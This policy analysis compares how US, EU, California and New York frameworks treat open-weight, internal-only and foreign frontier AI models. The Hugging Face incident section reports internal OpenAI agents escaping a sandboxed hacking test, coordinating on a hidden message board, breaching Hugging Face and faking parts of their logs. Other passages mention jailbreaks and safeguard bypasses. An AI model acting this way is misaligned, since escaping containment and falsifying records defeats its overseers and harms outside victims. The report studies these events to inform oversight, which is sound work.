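
If someone steals a closed model's weights and publishes them, the model does not become open-source under the AI Act, because the stolen weights come with no licence from the developer. The developer's duties stay the same. If the model has systemic risk, the Commission also expects the developer to report the theft as a serious incident, even if the model copied its own weights out of the company's systems. The guidelines don't discuss people who offer a service based on stolen weights. These people may not count as providers unless they modify the model heavily, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed.

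In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed thieves among those who could use a closed model, so it evidently considered a stolen model still closed. It didn't say what would happen if the thieves posted the weights online. If that counted as publication, the leaked model might have become the new "most advanced" published model, raising the threshold for every other closed model.

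A leak during the 30-day US review would raise a similar problem. The reported clause protects open models after their release, but the available accounts don't make clear whether a leak counts as a release. This uncertainty matters most to companies that download the leaked copy, because they wouldn't know whether the clause also protects them.

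## Arguments for and against reviewing only closed models

The White House has not explained publicly why it left open models out of its framework, so the arguments for the exemption come from companies, researchers and individual officials. Some argue that open models are less capable than closed ones and therefore less dangerous. Others argue that a review would slow American developers of open models but not their Chinese competitors. Still others say that published weights already let outsiders test a model and keep a few companies from controlling AI. Critics reply that developers cannot withdraw weights once they are published, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

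A review is a much smaller step than a ban on publishing weights, and some common arguments against a ban have little force against a review.

### How far open models trail closed ones

One argument for reviewing only closed models is that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and that less capable models are less dangerous. If both claims are true, officials with few testers should spend their time on closed models.

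Most measurements support the first premise. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. Between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open model scored an average of 8 points below the best closed one on this index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January, its successor scores 155 in May, and an open model scores 151 in June. The open model is then about one month behind, because the leading model scored below 151 until May, even though open developers took five months to match the January model. Epoch AI also counts an open model as having caught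 up if its estimated score is lower than the closed model's, but not significantly lower. If it required a strictly higher score, the average lag would be six months.

The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models.

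Government testers have found similar lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months* reports that CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar in overall capabilities to an OpenAI model from December and in hacking skills to an Anthropic model from February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

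Two later estimates show how much the result depends on the test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

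| Source | Date (2026) | Open model | Skill measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | Best available each day | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
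| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. It beat the leading American models in a test of building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its general index, which put it third overall, six points above GLM-5.2 and within three points of the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

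Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never made the target run code of the attacker's choosing, which is the most serious result, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The US framework's threshold is a cyber test, so a high place in a general ranking does not show that an open model would reach that threshold.

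But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in.

Moonshot launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same general index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it a score of 55, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives it 46 or 47 in December, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time, which may explain the difference. The gap with the leading closed models may have widened since July, or the newer tests may separate the models more clearly.

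### What a lag of several months is worth

The second premise, that less capable models are less dangerous, is weaker. A model's danger depends on what people can do with it, and the release of a better model doesn't reduce that. If open models are six months behind, an ability that first appears in a closed model in April will be available to everyone in October, without the closed developer's safeguards.

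Something like this has already happened. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability led to the US order, became known in April. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited this report in a joint investigation and concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The committees' evidence implies a gap of five months and Barry's implies six or seven, so they differ by less than the committees' wording suggests.

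Epoch AI's *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A fix can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models at the time.

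Supporters of the exemption can reply that a delay is valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Early access for trusted partners in the US framework serves this purpose. Officials who test closed models also learn roughly what open models will be able to do later, as NTIA noted in 2024.

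How much the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that tests models, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Officials also can't use tests of closed models to predict when a particular open model will catch up. They had to test Kimi K3 to learn that it came close to the leaders in general ability but lagged far behind in hacking, and they had to test the model Z.ai released afterwards to learn that it was much stronger at hacking.

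The published gaps also don't account for safeguards, because the British and American institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards before comparing the models with Kimi K3. An ordinary criminal has to use a closed model with the safeguards on. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it set, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. This made GLM-5.2, the weaker model, more useful to someone with bad intentions who could not get around the refusals.

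Using an open model can also be far cheaper. AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated network attack with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the cost of one with Anthropic's. DeepSeek's model got less far in each attempt, so more attempts would not necessarily lead to more successful attacks. But many attacks on real networks need only one success among many targets.

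### Which models attackers use

Attackers already use both open and closed models. In the clearest case involving an open model, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing computer systems, powered by a DeepSeek model.

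Some cases also involve closed models. The New York Times reported that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI to plan attacks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were also closed, and OpenAI itself was running them. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in closed models from xAI and Google.

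Known cases may undercount the misuse of open models. The developer of a closed model can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody has logs for copies of an open model on private machines. These cases therefore can't show which kind of model attackers misuse more. They do show that attackers use open models even though those models lag closed ones by several months, so the argument from capability supports testing closed models first but not exempting open ones.

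### Competition with Chinese developers

The second argument for the exemption is about competition. Supporters say that a review takes developers time, that Chinese companies would not take part, and that the United States would be worse off if the world's businesses relied on Chinese open models.

The third premise has wide support in Washington. The House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because these were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American models, and that no American open model could compete on both price and performance. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said that the administration is "extremely interested" in building up American open-source AI, according to Tech Brew, which considers this the likelier reason for the exemption. But the White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026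 doesn't mention open weights, as Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, although the strategy states that its lists are not complete.

In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, 25 companies published an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They argued that American leadership in AI depended on an open-model ecosystem available to developers worldwide. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla among the signatories. OpenAI did not sign at first but had joined by July 26. Amazon and Anthropic did not sign. Washington was then discussing restrictions on Chinese models and export controls on weights, and the companies had not yet seen the final framework. The letter is therefore good evidence that they want support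 for open models, but weaker evidence that they would object to a month of voluntary testing.

Both sides have strong commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which according to Prior were lobbying for tighter restrictions on open releases, sell access to closed models that compete with open ones. Amazon did not sign the letter but had its own open-weight model by December.

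#### How much a review would cost

The US review lasts up to 30 days. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by four months, so a delay a quarter that long could matter to a company competing with Chinese rivals. A small developer might also find it harder than OpenAI would to meet the government's security conditions.

But open developers already accept delays of this kind. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later GLM-5.3 was still the top open model on Epoch AI's hacking index. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model as a service, and its successor's weights within 12 days.

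Government testers can use that interval. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before the promised release of the weights. The only obstacle they reported was that Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. An American developer that launched a hosted version before releasing the weights could give officials the same opportunity with little difficulty. The testing would come too late to affect the hosted launch, but the developer could still act on the results before publishing the weights.

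#### Whether the exemption helps Chinese developers

Some critics think the exemption could help China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, said the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". American developers of closed models have to prepare for a review that their cheaper Chinese competitors don't face.

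Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy replied that the framework was never going to be "the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. This is a good argument against ending the exemption to fix the imbalance. Moonshot and Z.ai would still not volunteer their models, so the only new participants would be American open developers, and the Chinese companies would gain an advantage over them too. Adding American open models would therefore not remove the drawback that Chan and Venkatasubramanian identified in reviewing only some of the competitors.

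The competition argument supports keeping a review short and predictable more than it supports having no review, because developers of the most capable open models already test them before release and could let the government review them during that period.

### Outside testing and the spread of power

Supporters of open models also argue that publishing a model's weights allows outsiders to scrutinise it. Anyone with the weights can examine the model's internal calculations, repeat another team's experiment on the same version, or change the model and see how it behaves. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires this access. Venkatasubramanian, who criticised the exemption, also told reporters that he was "very worried" about researchers losing access to Chinese models, according to Prior.

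People use open models for defence as well as research. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than most defenders.

Outside testers can replace a government review only if they find problems while someone can still act on them. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. If it had found a grave danger, it could have warned defenders and the developer could have trained a safer successor, but neither could have withdrawn the existing copies. A review before release also doesn't prevent outside testing afterwards. The benefits of outside testing are a strong reason to let developers publish weights, but they don't justify reviewing only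 closed models.

The argument about power is similar. If only a few companies hold the best models, they can set prices, decide which uses to allow and withdraw services that others depend on. Chan thinks the administration fears "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. With open weights, other people can build what the big companies neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

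The largest open models spread power less widely than their licences allow. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips (80 gigabytes per chip). A university or company can afford that many chips, but few individuals can, so most people would use the model through a hosting company. They could at least choose between hosts, which users of a closed model often can't.

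A voluntary review would leave all of these people free to use the weights after publication. It would concentrate power further if officials used it to favour particular companies or delay open releases indefinitely. Because the framework is secret, developers can't use its text to rule this out. That is a good reason to publish the rules and set a firm time limit, for closed models as well as open ones.

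### Published weights cannot be recalled

One argument for including open models is that once weights are published, nobody can withdraw them or keep their safeguards in place. AISI therefore calls the risk from open models with dangerous capabilities "persistent and irreversible". The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Bengio and colleagues noted that many users would still lack the skill or motive to do this.

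Skipping a review does more harm if the model is open. Suppose that a month after a company launches an unreviewed model, officials discover that it can break into a type of server that many hospitals use. The developer of a closed model can block requests for such attacks the same day, but the developer of an open one can only help the hospitals repair their servers before attackers notice.

One objection is that a review of an open model is "pretty toothless", in Tech Brew's words, because anyone can remove the safeguards that officials have checked. This is a sound criticism of testing safeguards, but the US threshold depends on what a model can do, and a test of capabilities is just as useful if someone later removes the safeguards. If officials found the hospital flaw before release, the developer could wait until hospitals had repaired their servers, retrain the model without the relevant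 material, or offer it only as a service. The framework is voluntary, so officials couldn't force the developer to do any of these things, but the same is true for developers of closed models.

In 2024, NTIA instead asked how much risk open weights add beyond the risk that closed models and other existing technology already pose. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. The measurements and attacks of 2026 are the kind of evidence it wanted the government to collect.

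The same reasoning gives the best current argument for the exemption. If anyone can download GLM-5.3, an American open model that is worse at hacking adds little danger, and testing it for a month would protect almost nobody. The open models best at hacking have been Chinese, so a review of American ones might have found nothing new so far. But this argument would fail as soon as an American company prepared an open model that was better at hacking than any already public, and the exemption would cover that model too.

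American open models may be getting closer to that point. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo has reached the level of Claude Fable 5 on general benchmarks. Fable 5 is one of the models the US government put under an export control order in June. Ergo may still be much worse at hacking, as Kimi K3 was, but under the reported exemption, officials have no reason to check.

Officials could limit the burden by reviewing only open models that seem likely to surpass the best open model available. Most open developers would then never face a review, since few of them lead the field. The diffusion rule of 2025 used a similar comparison to decide which closed models needed an export licence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested testing all powerful models, though he wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", according to Semafor. His company would benefit if its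 open competitors faced the same review, though it would still face one itself.

### Whether developers would publish weights to avoid review

Exempting open models from review gives closed developers a small reason to publish their weights, but it is probably too small to matter for a successful closed model. Suppose a model would earn $40 million a month for ten months, until a better model replaced it. A 30-day review delay would cost the company one month of sales, or a tenth of the total. Publishing the weights would avoid the delay, but other companies could then host the model and sell access to it. If they took more than a tenth of the revenue, publishing would cost the company more than the review.

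The company can also avoid review more easily by declining it and keeping the weights private. Publishing the weights to avoid review makes sense only if the company wants to stay on good terms with the government and has little to lose from giving them away. That might describe a company whose closed model is good enough to qualify but attracts few paying customers, or one that earns most of its money from chips or cloud services and wants as many people as possible to use the model.

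The exemption can influence developers in other ways. A company undecided about publishing a model might announce an open release early, since the intention to publish may be enough to exempt the model. A closed developer might lobby the government to review its competitors' open models too. If customers treat a reviewed model as an approved one, as officials reportedly feared, some open developers would want to take part in reviews.

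None of the accounts of the framework by Axios, Tech Brew or The Next Web describes a developer that published weights to avoid review. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the framework is only four months old and a company with that motive would be unlikely to announce it. American companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, especially competition from cheap Chinese models, so Amazon's release of Ergo after August doesn't show that it wanted to escape the review. But if the exemption changed a company's decision, a model capable enough to concern the government would be released untested, and its developer could not withdraw the weights afterward.

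## Closed models used only inside a company or made abroad

A closed model can meet every definition of "frontier" and still fall outside a rule that applies only after a model is released. Its developer may use it internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. A developer in another country may never deal with the government that wrote the rule.

### One model from training to launch

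Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented closed model from Seattle, starts training on August 1, 2026. At the speed the European Commission assumes, 20,000 H100 chips finish both stages of training in 118 days, on November 26. The company's programmers start using Heron on December 1. The banks, one of which is in New York, get access on March 1, 2027, and the public on April 12. The company has revenues above $500 million and plans to sell in the EU from April.

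| Stage | US order | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts, August 1 | Developer may ask whether Heron will be covered | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment begins | Developer's duties begin | Not yet in force |
| Internal use, December 1 | Nothing | Disputed | Summaries of internal risks | Same as California from January 1, if staff in New York develop or use Heron |
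| Government testing, January 30 | Access for up to 30 days | Nothing new | Not a deployment | Not a deployment |
| Banks get access, March 1 | Review period ends | Nothing new, unless a bank is in the EU | Public report due | Public report due |
| Public launch, April 12 | Nothing | Heron is on the market | New report only if Heron has changed substantially | Same as California |

California's law applies from the start of training, as do some of the AI Act's duties for a model that will be sold in the EU. Under AGORA's copy of the California act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. Heron's developer therefore qualifies on August 1, although Heron doesn't pass 10^26 operations until about the last day of training.

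Several of the act's duties concern internal use. A large developer's published safety framework must describe how the company reviews risks before deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight during internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act doesn't define "extensively", so the developer has to judge whether, for example, a trial by ten programmers counts.

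In California, giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. The government's tests in January are therefore not a deployment, but the banks' access in March is, so the company must publish its report on Heron by March.

New York's definitions are the same, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If nobody in New York works on Heron or uses it, the act doesn't apply until the New York bank gets access. A large developer must file its disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, so a developer with programmers in Manhattan would have to file before those programmers started using the model. Large developers also need the state's agreement to report on internal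 risks less often than every three months.

Under the White House order, the period of government access depends on a planned release to "other trusted partners". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework, interprets this as giving the government exclusive access before any other entity gets the model. Even on that reading, the developer's own staff presumably don't count as another entity. Heron's programmers can use the model for 60 days before government testing begins, and indefinitely if the company cancels the launch.

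### Internal use under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the market, which the Act defines as "the first making available" of the model in the EU. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. This includes both providing API access and copying the model onto a customer's own machines.

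The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If Heron's developer used the model to screen job applicants in a Dublin office, it would probably have placed Heron on the market, even without selling it to anyone.

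A company whose programmers use a model only to build the next one is harder to classify. Recitals are explanatory passages that help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the duties don't apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Heron would be such a model, and the recital doesn't settle which sentence prevails.

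*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside a company, but describes one way it could. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs tools and permissions, and connecting it to them creates an "AI system". The Act covers providers that put a system into service, including "for own use in the Union". Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is in service. Internal use could therefore bring a model under the Act even if the model is never sold.

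The main objection is that the Act's article on scope mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems. For general-purpose models it mentions only "placing on the market", so legislators may have deliberately left out internal models.

The Act also exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow and compares it with EU chemicals law, which separates small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On that comparison, using Heron to build the company's next commercial model would be product research, and the exemption would not apply. Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, takes this to mean before any deployment, internal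 or external.

The Act is also hard to apply to Heron because the company's programmers are in Seattle, which means it is not using the model "in the Union". Pistillo argues that the Act could also apply where people in the EU use a system's output, but that argument would be hard to extend to code that never leaves the company.

The dispute matters less for a model that will eventually go on sale in the EU. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, which the Commission says begins with the main training run. Heron's developer would therefore have to include December and January in that work. But a company that kept its model out of the EU altogether could argue that it was never a provider.

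### Stronger models inside the companies

Developers have long used models before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it publicly. Google DeepMind built its Gemini models into a coding agent that improved the company's chip design and the training of those models. OpenAI also aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had done so.

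A company's best internal model may also have fewer safeguards than the one it sells. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the difference in capability between internal and released models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A government that waits for a release would then know less and less about the most capable models.

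#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to an "internal-only research model". GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of about the same size, also took part. OpenAI had begun training the research model in May or June and did not intend to release it.

The models were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Copies of the research model stuck on these tasks got around the restrictions, left messages for one another on a message board and searched outside systems for answers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

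There had been earlier signs. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during training, and an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On July 5 the security team responded to an outage the agents had caused, but the team's leaders did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. An alert on July 19 finally led OpenAI to the activity, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

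OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it applies to its customers' models. It later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If that result holds more widely, a model can be reasonably safe as a product and still be dangerous in the company's own laboratory, and a review of the product alone would miss that danger.

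Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI or from investigators it invited. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own account, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

#### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and its definition of an incident doesn't depend on whether the model has been released. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". Three of the act's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

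The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Their reading fits the act's wording better.

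Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, but they wrote in July, before the METR investigation was published on August 26. Mission Local reports that the investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Deception is now easier to argue than when the state official spoke, but it would still be difficult to prove that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's Attorney General has opened an investigation.

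New York's act has a 72-hour deadline but defines incidents the same way, so it would probably have led to the same result. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, and that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

The summaries of internal risk could in principle warn the state earlier. Developers can send them confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the act exempts the summaries from public-records requests. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, and the act sets no minimum standard for these. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules reward a company for assessing less. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In August, the chair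 of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### Testing early or just before launch

Axios reports that officials prefer to test nearly finished models, which would mean testing Heron in February, after two months of internal use. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in industry wanted to cut the 90 days in the order's earlier draft to 14. With 90 days, officials could have started on December 1, the day Heron's programmers did, but with 14 they would have started on February 15.

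Earlier testing would give the developer more time to fix problems and let officials learn about the model while the company was already relying on it. OpenAI's agents started leaving messages for one another two months before they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. A review just before launch would have come too late for such a model, or would not have happened at all.

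But an early test can also mislead. Heron's second stage of training improves its programming ability, so officials who tested it in late October, after the first stage, would probably underestimate its hacking ability. They would have to test it again before launch, even though they have a small staff and other models to review. If the framework restricts access for the developer's own employees, as Nolan understood it to, each extra review would also interrupt the company's research.

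Early testing is also risky in itself. The Hugging Face incident happened during a safety test, because measuring a model's full hacking ability meant leaving off some of its safeguards. OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments more strictly and pausing some training, at what it called "significant cost and delays". Government testers would need equally strong isolation for an unfinished model whose behaviour they knew less well.

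Periodic reporting is another way to learn about internal models without waiting for a launch. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before release. The American order would allow something similar, since developers can approach officials during development, but they don't have to.

### Closed models from foreign developers

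The AI Act applies to providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". If a company in Hangzhou made Heron and sold API access to a bank in Frankfurt, it would have the same duties as a company in Paris. It would also need to appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there.

The Hangzhou company could come under the Act even if it sold only to a software firm in Singapore. If that firm built Heron into a product and sold the product in Europe, the Commission would normally treat the Hangzhou company as the model's provider. The Hangzhou company can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out use of the model in the EU. The duties then pass to the Singapore firm.

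New York's act could also apply to the Hangzhou company once a bank in New York used the model. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location. But it is doubtful that either state could do much to a company with no staff or property in the United States.

The US framework gives officials far less influence over foreign developers. The order doesn't exclude them, so the Hangzhou company could ask for a review. But it would gain little from showing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and declining would do it little harm unless it had American contracts.

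American officials can test a foreign closed model once it is on sale, as any customer can. They did this with Kimi K3 before the promised release of its weights. They need the developer's help to examine a closed model before launch.

Axios lists other measures American officials have considered for Chinese models. One was an order that would let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. This would do little about a closed model that runs on servers in China. Adding the developer to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions, would have more effect because it could cut off unlicensed American access. Both measures would apply to models already in use, so neither would let officials review a model before release.

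### American closed models abroad

An American review doesn't replace any duty under the AI Act. If one of the first banks to get access to Heron were in Frankfurt, the company would have placed Heron on the EU market on March 1, six weeks before the public launch. The company might not be able to choose that bank, because under the order developers select trusted partners together with the government. Axios reports that it is unclear whether even foreign governments could qualify as partners.

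The US government has more direct power over foreign access to American models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control power against Anthropic, giving the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. Anthropic then suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. At first, only partners designated by US agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Because both models were closed, Anthropic could cut off customers in every country at once, including customers whose own governments had no objection to the models.

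## Whether a voluntary framework binds closed developers

An American developer can decline a review under Executive Order 14409 without breaking any rule. But in the four weeks after President Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its own. Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States now licenses closed frontier models in practice.

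### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes this disclaimer as left over from a dispute. In May, officials cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had objected by phone. One worry was that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, the president signed a version that kept the disclaimer and cut the review period from 90 days to 30. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because it let companies comply without delaying releases.

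The disclaimer limits only section 3 of the order and leaves officials' powers under other laws intact. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* therefore overstates its effect in saying that it "slams the door" on an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Under section 5(c) nobody can enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue officials for ignoring the disclaimer. The order puts no enforceable duty on developers either. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it creates no new civil liability.

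### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 was for a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic had therefore already done much of what developers would later be asked to do under the framework.

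Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

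In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models internally.

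Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a closed model over something people could do with a downloaded one.

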